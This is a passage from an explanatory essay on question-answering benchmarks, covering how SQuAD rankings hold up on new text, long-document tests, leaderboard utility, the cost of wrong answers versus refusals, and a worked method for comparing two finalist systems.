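A high score with AddSent can also be misleading. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on passages with such sentences, its F1 with AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the passage, and the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

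The 2017 scores are out of date. When Miller and colleagues later tested XLNet with AddSent, it scored 76.5, about 30 points more than the best system in the original study.

### New test sets for old systems

Miller and colleagues wanted to know how systems perform on ordinary text, rather than on text designed to cause mistakes, like AddSent's. They used SQuAD's original procedure, with almost the same instructions and web form, to collect new questions on four sources: other Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested more than 100 of the systems stored on CodaLab with these questions.

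They split the change in a system's score into three parts:

old test score − new test score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

- The *adaptivity gap* is the old test score minus the system's true score on that kind of text. It is positive if developers have, over many submissions, selected systems that happen to suit the old test questions.
- The *distribution gap* is the true score on the old kind of text minus the true score on the new kind.
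- The *generalisation gap* is the true score on the new kind of text minus the new test score. It comes only from the chance selection of new questions, so an ordinary confidence interval covers it.

The new Wikipedia questions are the best check for an adaptivity gap, because the kind of text hardly changes. Scores fell by only 1.5 F1 points on average, and systems' scores on the new questions rose almost linearly with their scores on the original test set. If developers had been overfitting to that test set, the later systems' scores on the new questions would have leveled off.

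The line has a slope of 0.92, so a one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 0.92 points on the new one. XLNet lost 2.7 points and the copy of BiDAF lost 0.7. The new questions are probably a little harder, or their reference answers a little less consistent, because the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and their average also fell by 2.7 points. Mild overfitting from repeated submissions could cause the pattern in the systems' scores, but it can't explain the fall in human scores.

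Three submissions scored much higher on the public development set than on the hidden test because their developers had trained them on the development questions. AddSent uses those same questions, and one of the three ranked 23rd of 93 on the SQuAD test but 7th on AddSent.

The results for all four sources were:

| New test set | Average fall, systems | Average fall, people | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
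| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight-line fit to the old scores explains. By this measure, SQuAD scores predict scores on other texts very well, even on texts where every system does much worse.

Miller and colleagues couldn't find out why Reddit and Amazon were so difficult. They compared answer types, grammar and the reasoning the questions require, but these explained little. On Reddit, for example, the different mix of answer types would account for only two or three of the 14 points lost.

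### How far similar systems spread

A high R² is less reassuring for close competitors. The SQuAD scores of these systems run from 54.7 to 95.1, and over such a wide range a line can fit well even if many systems are several points away from it. The published scores allow a rough estimate of the typical distance:

distance from the line = slope × standard deviation of SQuAD scores × √((1 − R²) ÷ R²)

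The standard deviation of the SQuAD scores is about 6.9 points. If the distances follow a bell curve and are independent, they also give the chance that a lead on SQuAD survives on the new text:

| New test | Typical distance from the line | Chance that a 1-point lead survives | Chance that a 5-point lead survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.6 | 85% | over 99% |
| *New York Times* | 1.2 | 72% | over 99% |
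| Reddit | 2.7 | 62% | 94% |
| Amazon | 3.3 | 61% | 93% |
| AddSent (R² of 0.73) | 6.3 | 57% | 80% |

A system that leads another by one point on SQuAD is only slightly more likely than not to lead on Amazon reviews, while one that leads by five points is fairly sure to stay ahead. Two versions of the same system probably keep their order more often, because their scores tend to rise or fall together.

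The real scores don't follow a smooth bell curve. Of twelve systems that scored between 85.1 and 86.0 on SQuAD, ten scored between 67.7 and 70.3 on Amazon, but ensembles of Interactive AoA Reader and Conductor-net scored only 63.0 and 62.3. These two also scored lowest of the group on the *New York Times*, so they seem to be generally worse at adapting to new text, a weakness that doesn't show in their SQuAD scores.

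The largest upset was XLNet's fall from first place on SQuAD and the new Wikipedia questions to 34th on the *New York Times*, where its F1 dropped from 95.1 to 84.4. A variant called XLNet-123 lost only 2.2 points. XLNet's exact-match score fell by about 40 points, much more than its F1, so most of its answers must still have overlapped with the right ones. This looks more like a fault in how the program handled the text than a failure to understand it. Miller and colleagues ruled out unusual characters and punctuation as the cause.

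A system can also resist one kind of change and not another. These four single systems all scored between 80 and 82 on SQuAD:

| System | SQuAD | Reddit | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor-net | 81.9 | 62.2 | 53.5 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 65.8 | 36.4 |
| AVIQA | 80.5 | 67.7 | 39.3 |
| Smarnet | 80.2 | 59.0 | 50.9 |

Conductor-net is 17 points ahead of DocQA on AddSent but almost four points behind on Reddit. Eight systems in this range have scores on both tests, and 20 of their 28 pairs change order from one test to the other, so it makes little sense to call a system "robust" without naming the change it withstands.

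More varied training data sometimes helps a system on other texts. Delphi, which its developers trained on six datasets for a 2019 competition, scored about the same as a system called SpanBERT on SQuAD (94.7 and 94.6) but higher on Amazon (87.7 and 84.8). Other systems from the same competition showed little or no such benefit.

### Training again on each dataset

These tests all measure how a system trained for SQuAD does on new text. Someone who can train a system on their own text would instead want to know whether the modelling approach that does best on SQuAD will also do best on that text. To find out, Liu and colleagues trained and tested 20 approaches separately on each of 32 datasets.

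They define the *concurrence* of two datasets as the correlation between the approaches' scores on one and their scores on the other. For the order alone, they use Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Twenty approaches make 190 pairs. The concurrence of SQuAD with five other datasets written by people was:

| Dataset | Main difference from SQuAD | τ | Pairs in opposite orders (approx.) |
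|---|---|---|---|
| QAMR | very short passages | 0.94 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | questions that combine passages | 0.92 | 8 |
| NewsQA | news articles | 0.87 | 12 |
| Natural Questions | real Google searches | 0.84 | 15 |
| DROP | counting and arithmetic | 0.77 | 22 |

Liu and colleagues treat any concurrence above 0.8 as high. The order of the systems was stable even when they were trained on only 20,000 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, with a concurrence of 0.94 with the full dataset.

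DrQA also beats BiDAF on the other five datasets, so the low score of the copy that Wadhwa and colleagues trained was probably specific to that copy. DocQA and DrQA have similar scores, with DocQA ahead on four of the six datasets.

Rankings can also reverse between systems whose scores are far apart. BERT's smaller version led FusionNet by 8.6 points on SQuAD, a gap far too large to be chance, but trailed it by 5.2 on DROP. Someone who used the SQuAD scores to choose between them for passages full of numbers would have chosen the wrong one.

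The ranking did not hold on bAbI, a set of computer-generated tasks with questions such as who walked into which room. With 900 training examples per task, most approaches were either almost perfect or hardly better than guessing, so their scores gave little basis for ranking them.

High concurrence doesn't show that two datasets measure understanding, either. Liu and colleagues made one dataset in which each passage is 150 random words and each question is a garbled copy of the words around the answer. It ranked the older networks much as SQuAD does, so for those networks a SQuAD ranking may largely reflect skill at matching similar words. The two rankings no longer agreed for models first trained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT.

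An approach can do well on a dataset where a system trained elsewhere does badly. Sen and Saffari trained BERT separately on five datasets and tested every resulting system on all of them. The F1 scores were:

| Tested on | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Natural Questions | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| NewsQA | 41.1 | 60.1 |
| TriviaQA | 46.7 | 58.7 |
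| QuAC | 20.2 | 33.3 |

Part of the difference comes from each dataset's conventions. Answers average 14 words in QuAC and three in SQuAD, so a system trained on SQuAD gives answers that are too short for QuAC even when it finds the right place in the text. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the source of the text, so their figures are better evidence of how a change of text affects a trained system.

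The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Fifteen of Jia and Liang's 16 systems scored within 12 points of each other on the original passages, so even moderate differences in robustness change their ranking. The 93 later submissions covered a much wider range of scores, and those that did better on SQuAD usually did better with AddSent too. On text from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon, SQuAD scores were a good guide to which systems were strong or weak, but not to the order of systems with similar scores.

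### Language models and altered passages

Today's language models were trained on most of Wikipedia, so they may answer a SQuAD question correctly from memory instead of from the passage, which BiDAF could not do. Recent tests change the passage to address this problem.

The mildest change to a text is an ordinary edit. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced passages in nine datasets with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only questions whose answers were still in the text. (This is a different Wu from those behind Errudite and the study of missing definitions.) BERT and 15 similar models lost very little. On SQuAD 1.1, their F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.0% of its original value, which is too little to change a ranking except among systems that were already nearly tied.

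Wu and colleagues then looked at 384 SQuAD 2.0 questions that at least one of these models had answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it. The kind of edit made little difference, and vandalism sometimes led to a correct answer. The position of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged for 34.5% of the answerable questions in this group, compared with 71.5% in a group that every model still got right. Larger language models also failed on many of the 384 questions. Errors therefore carry over from one kind of model to another, but these results can't be used to estimate how often a language model would fail after a typical edit, because the questions were chosen from smaller models' failures.

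A stricter test makes the passage contradict what the model learned in training. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) takes passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA and replaces the name that answers the question with another of the same type, such as one city for another. A model should answer with the new name, but it will give the old one if it relies on memory instead of the passage. The dataset has 99,094 such examples and is meant for training as well as testing.

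Training on altered passages can teach a model to follow the passage it is given. *Understanding QA generation* (2026) reports on BanglaT5, a small Bangla-language model trained on both true and altered passages. Its answers were about as similar to the passage's answer when the passage was altered (0.87) as when it was true (0.86). But when the model had to ignore an altered passage and answer from its own knowledge, the similarity to the right answer was only 0.23, so it had not learned to keep its own knowledge separate from the passage.

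Another approach is to remove the answer from the passage. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with two passages, one with enough information to answer it and one without. The model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. If it gives the correct answer from the second passage, it has probably recalled it from its training data. SQuAD 1.1 would give that answer full marks, so its ranking can favour the model that has memorised the most. FaithEval, described in *Thomson* (2026), has 2,400 questions with missing information. It has another 1,500 where documents contradict one another and the model has to point out the conflict. In one example, the text gives the number of people who drove alone in 2009 but gives the number who shared cars only for 2015. When asked which group was larger in 2009, the model should answer "unknown".

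### Long documents

SQuAD passages average about 120 words, and models that do equally well at that length can differ greatly on longer texts. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests models as agents that use tools to gather information, so it measures more than reading. With 8,000 tokens of material, most models scored above 70%, and leading commercial models did about as well as open-weight ones such as GLM-4.7. A gap opened at around 32,000 tokens, and at greater lengths the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open-weight ones.

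Plain question answering over documents also gets harder as the text gets longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the scores of 11 models fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Length could matter more than model size. Llama 3.1 405B scored 58.3% with 128,000 tokens, while Qwen3 4B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters, scored 79.4% with 32,000. Scores fell most on questions that combine facts from several documents, where Qwen3 Coder 480B dropped from 93.1% to 60.7%.

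A ranking can change on other texts because some models lose more accuracy than others. *SagaScale* (2026) tests models on questions about complete novels. Most models became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The loss was smaller when a model searched the book in several steps instead of reading it all at once.

A task can be hard for reasons other than the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens and makes the tasks harder in other ways. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some of the easier versions, but every model's score fell sharply as the difficulty rose. Most runs had a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, which may explain part of the fall. So two models can score similarly on a long-document test because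 both can handle the length, but still differ on harder questions about the same text.

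## Choosing between systems with similar scores

Even on the right kind of text, when two systems have the same score, one can be much more useful to a given user than the other. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) analyses this with the economic concept of *utility*, the benefit that someone gets from a product. It treats a leaderboard as a consumer whose utility depends only on a system's rank. A user's utility also depends on the system's size, running cost and delay, and on how well it works on unusual text and for different groups of people.

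### What the score leaves out

In one example from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, a simple model based on short word sequences scores 78% on a task, an older neural network scores 81%, and the best system, based on BERT, scores 92%. A small, fast model that scored 85% would suit many users, but it would rank far from first, so a developer who wants a high rank has no reason to build it. On the SNLI leaderboard, most submitted systems were large and scored above 85%.

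Developers do build models that are cheaper to run for other reasons. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of its performance on language tests. But someone who reads only the ranking can't tell which systems give up a little performance to be much smaller and faster.

A single ranking is good enough for drawing up a shortlist, since a system that led by five points on SQuAD usually still led when the text changed. It is much harder to defend as a way to pick one system from that shortlist. The usual defence is that research needs a shared target, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky grant that leaderboards helped to produce more accurate models. A single number is also quick to read.

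Running costs can decide between systems with similar scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests language models, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, a difference of $43,700 over 10,000 tasks. Astra also wrote about a third as many tokens, which usually means a shorter wait. A question about one passage would cost far less than these tasks, and the cost ratio between the two models could be different.

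The same two models were further apart on documents. GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, measures professional reasoning about 100 PDF files totaling 4,592 pages. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks and Fable 26.2%. With only 100 documents, part of that gap could be due to chance. The scoring rule also reflects a judgment about how serious different errors are. A response passes only if it meets every criterion that the experts set, so a missed footnote counts as much as a nonsensical answer.

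An average can hide unfairness too. Suppose 80% of the questions are in German and 20% in Turkish. A system that answers 80% correctly in both languages has the same average as one that answers 85% correctly in German and 60% in Turkish. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest reporting the score for the worst-served group, which would be 80% for the first system and 60% for the second.

Because users want different things, one proposal is for leaderboards to require figures for size, delay and energy use and let readers set their own weights, rather than to create a better universal ranking. Readers could find their weights by asking themselves what they would pay, for example, to cut a delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds. They can put a price on mistakes in the same way.

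### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with an answer in its passage, and systems A and B both answer 800 correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. A answers the other 200 wrongly, while B answers 50 wrongly and declines to answer 150.

If a wrong answer costs 10 units and a refusal costs 1, A's mistakes cost 2,000 and B's cost 650. The unit could be the few minutes that an employee needs to look up an answer after a refusal. A wrong answer costs more because somebody may act on it before anyone notices. Other prices give other totals:

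| Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of a refusal | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2,000 | 650 |
| 2 | 1 | 400 | 250 |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 3 | 200 | 500 |

The difference is always 150 × (harm from a wrong answer − harm from a refusal), so the choice doesn't matter when the two harms are equal. A refusal can even be worse than a wrong answer. If a search tool highlights its answer in the text, a reader may spot a bad answer at a glance, whereas a refusal leaves the reader with the whole document to search.

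A cautious system usually also declines some questions it would have got right. Suppose B gives 600 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and declines 350 times. It now trails A by 20 points on accuracy, but with the original penalties its total is 850, still less than half of A's. B gives 150 fewer wrong answers than A and declines 350 more questions, so its total is lower whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times (350 ÷ 150) the penalty for declining.

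Some systems attach a probability to each answer, and a user can then choose how cautious the system should be. Answering is worthwhile if the expected cost of a mistake is less than the cost of a refusal, which means:

probability of being right > 1 − (cost of a refusal ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for not answering, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If the penalties are 2 and 1, the threshold drops to 50%. This rule works only if the system's probabilities are reliable, and they weren't for the redefined words in Wu and Xiao's study.

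### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, measures this difference for current models. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, which it calls the "hallucination rate". In the example with equal accuracy, A's rate is 100% and B's is 25%.

The first two rates below come from Artificial Analysis' report on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the other three, the lowest it listed that month, from its *All evaluations* page. The last three columns show what each rate would mean if every model missed 200 of 1,000 questions, with the costs of 10 and 1:

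| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Declined | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum effort) | 92% | 184 | 16 | 1,856 |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 51% | 102 | 98 | 1,118 |
| G9v3-39A5B | 13% | 26 | 174 | 434 |
| G9v3-3B | 12% | 24 | 176 | 416 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1% | 2 | 198 | 218 |

The models differ in accuracy, so the costs only illustrate how much the rates matter. A low rate alone isn't enough to recommend a model, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, which has the lowest rate, is a very small model. GPT-6 Astra's improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol is more impressive, because Artificial Analysis found that it didn't reduce accuracy.

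The firm's combined index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. Compared with a right answer, a wrong answer therefore loses two points and a refusal loses one. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an index of 43, so about 24% of its answers must have been wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was therefore about 73%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A model with 45% right, 2% wrong and 53% declined would also have an index of 43. If a wrong answer instead carried 10 penalty points and a refusal carried 1, Fable would receive about 249 penalty points per 100 questions and the other model 73.

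AA-Omniscience tests how well a model recalls facts from training, without a passage to read. A model that guesses when it can't recall a fact may still decline to answer when a document doesn't contain the answer, or the reverse. These results are a good reason to measure refusals on a reading task, but they can't replace doing so.

### Rankings by language, subject and dataset

A user also has to ask whose questions produced the ranking. On the website Arena (formerly LMArena), people type a prompt, read responses from two models and vote for the better one. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

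probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

A ranking fitted to all the votes gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about one vote in ten. Moondra and colleagues then fitted 388 more rankings to groups of votes that shared a language, a language family, a type of task or a combination of these. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. Grok 4, third overall, came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

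Moondra and colleagues' main result is that five of these rankings together cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them gives the actual winner a high enough probability. This measure is generous, because any ranking with wide gaps and its exact reverse would together cover nearly every vote, as one of the two always favours the winner. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, about one per model, and the rankings were tested on the same votes they had been fitted to.

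Better evidence comes from comparing the language groups with random groups of votes, which produced much smaller gaps between models. If the random groups were as small as the language groups, language makes a real difference.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from the same site by subject. They had a language model describe each prompt, grouped similar descriptions, and arranged the groups into 53 categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI. The ranking for home maintenance correlated with the overall ranking at above 0.93, but the ranking for data processing and analysis correlated at only 0.60. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses.

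Votes are a poor guide for someone who needs correct answers, though. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check responses to math problems. When only one response in a pair was correct, voters chose the correct one 74% of the time. The site had also collected over 1,000 prompts that were simple greetings, and voters picked a winner for 79% of them.

A German benchmark comes closer to reading comprehension. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models for use in public administration. One task was to answer questions from a supplied text, with three datasets:

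| Dataset | Questions | Average length of text (words) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-QuAD | 4,710 | 214 | German versions of SQuAD's Wikipedia articles |
| KIKC QA | 72 | 394 | nine public-administration documents |
| FAQ-LAW | 129 | 5,573 | ministries' question pages on three laws |

The score averages four measures, three of which use GPT-4o mini as a judge. Mistral Large 2.1 came first with 0.704, and the tenth model scored 0.689. Dalerci and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish the leader from 15 other models, but they only checked whether confidence intervals overlapped, and a paired comparison would probably have distinguished more of them. They sensibly conclude that a buyer can choose within the top group by energy use or openness without giving up quality.

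The rankings on German-QuAD and KIKC QA correlated at 0.80, although one uses Wikipedia and the other official documents. Their correlations with the FAQ-LAW ranking were only 0.55 and 0.58. Qwen3 4B, a small model, came first on KIKC QA and 20th on FAQ-LAW. Its first place could be luck, since it was based on only 72 questions, but the share of its claims that the text supported also fell from 0.878 to 0.630, and Dalerci and colleagues found systematic errors when they read its answers about the long legal texts. The length of the documents may therefore matter more than their subject.

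Sixteen of the 39 models moved by at least five places between the full ranking and one based solely on the public dataset, German-QuAD, and six were in the top ten of both. A buyer who used German-QuAD alone would have found mostly good models but could not have relied on their order. Rank also depended on the measure, as GPT-OSS 120B came first for factual correctness but 17th for staying within the text.

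Someone with no labelled questions can have a model write them. In Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, language models generate the questions, answer them and mark one another. In one experiment, six models answered 25 questions in each of four fields. Gemini Flash ranked first overall. The third column shows how often each field's winner stayed first when Apartsin and Aperstein drew new sets of questions at random from the 25:

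| Field | Winner | Stayed first | Rank of Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 88% | 2 |
| Explaining code | GPT-4o mini | 60% | 3 |
| Legal analysis | Gemini Flash | 100% | 1 |
| Mathematics | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85% | 2 |

Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that a general leaderboard would mislead users in three of the four fields, because Gemini Flash is best only in law. But Gemini Flash never ranks below third, so a user who chose it might lose very little.

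Twenty-five questions are also too few to establish the full ranking. On the clinical ones, GPT-4o mini came first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last, but on another set of 40 clinical questions that Apartsin and Aperstein generated, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini (0.873 to 0.864). The winners in the four fields come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also did the marking. In other tests, leaving out judges from a model's own company didn't change any ranking, which makes favouritism less likely here but doesn't rule it out.

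### Using more than one system

If different systems are best at different questions, a user could keep several. An *ensemble* runs them all and combines their answers, while a *router* picks one system for each question.

Combining models has brought modest gains so far. An ensemble of BiDAF models did better than a single one on ordinary SQuAD passages, but not on passages with a misleading sentence, because the models all had the same weakness. The best router in Chen's experiment scored only about 0.4 points higher than the best single model, a difference that could be due to chance.

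A router falls far short of a perfect chooser because it has to pick a system before any answers are available, often from the wording of the question alone. Moondra and colleagues' five rankings don't solve this problem, since their coverage depends on picking the best-fitting ranking after the vote. A router is more likely to work when the systems' relative performance varies measurably with something known in advance, such as a document's language or length. Based on the German results, for example, someone might send short documents to Qwen3 4B and long laws to another model.

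Two systems can also be useful without a chooser. The user accepts an answer if both systems give it and treats any disagreement as a refusal. On the SQuAD development questions, BiDAF and DrQA were both wrong 2,385 times, and exactly one was right 2,242 times. BiDAF alone gave 3,418 wrong answers, which would cost 34,180 at 10 units each. The agreement rule would give at most 2,385 wrong answers and decline the 2,242 questions on which only one system was right, for a total of 26,092 or less. (This ignores the few cases where two correct answers differ in wording.)

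That saves about 24%, before the expense of running a second system. The rule is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a refusal, since it gives up 2,242 answers to avoid 1,033 mistakes. If both systems give the same wrong answer, the user gets no warning.

### Comparing two finalists on one's own documents

A user who has narrowed the choice to two systems can run a small test:

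1. Set the requirements and prices first. Remove any system that is too slow or too expensive, or that would send confidential documents to an outside company. Then decide what a wrong answer and a refusal cost, before any results can influence the decision.
2. Draw about 400 real questions at random, with their documents. Take only a few per document, and keep the questions that the documents don't answer. Set aside a second sample for later.
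3. Run both systems with the settings planned for real use and save every answer. Give each system a prompt that suits it. When Dalerci and colleagues tried three prompts on a summarising task, some of the 15 models moved by up to seven places.
4. Read the questions on which the answers differ, without knowing which system wrote which answer. Matching answers can't affect the comparison, but check a sample of them too, because both systems may be wrong too often to use.
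5. Add up the costs and test the difference.

Suppose system A always answers and system B sometimes declines. On 320 of the 400 questions, both are right or both are wrong. The other 80 questions decide the comparison:

| A | B | Questions | Extra cost of A | Extra cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | declines | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| right | wrong | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| wrong | declines | 24 | 216 | 0 |
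| wrong | right | 24 | 240 | 0 |

System A correctly answers 32 questions that System B gets wrong, and B correctly answers 24 that A gets wrong. A leads by two percentage points, but McNemar's test gives a z of 8 ÷ √56, or about 1.1, so the lead could easily be chance.

The costs give a much clearer result. A costs a total of 456 more than B on some questions and 140 less on others, so B costs 316 less overall. Dividing 316 by the square root of the sum of the squared cost differences on each question, about 75, gives a z of 4.2. B is cheaper as long as a wrong answer costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a refusal, so the user doesn't need exact prices.

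Reading the examples on which systems disagree can also change how much weight someone gives each kind of error. Jung and colleagues watched ten people with experience of AI models choose a model for a particular job. One person choosing a model for mathematics teaching gave less weight to its failures at comparing decimals because students could probably do that themselves. Another ignored a 100% win rate because it came from too few examples.

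If the two systems' errors still seem about equally harmful, the cheaper or faster system is the reasonable choice. Otherwise, the user should run both systems on the second sample, especially after changing a prompt in response to the first results. The user should also test again when either model is updated. GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model that guesses too often for a job in one version may be acceptable in the next.
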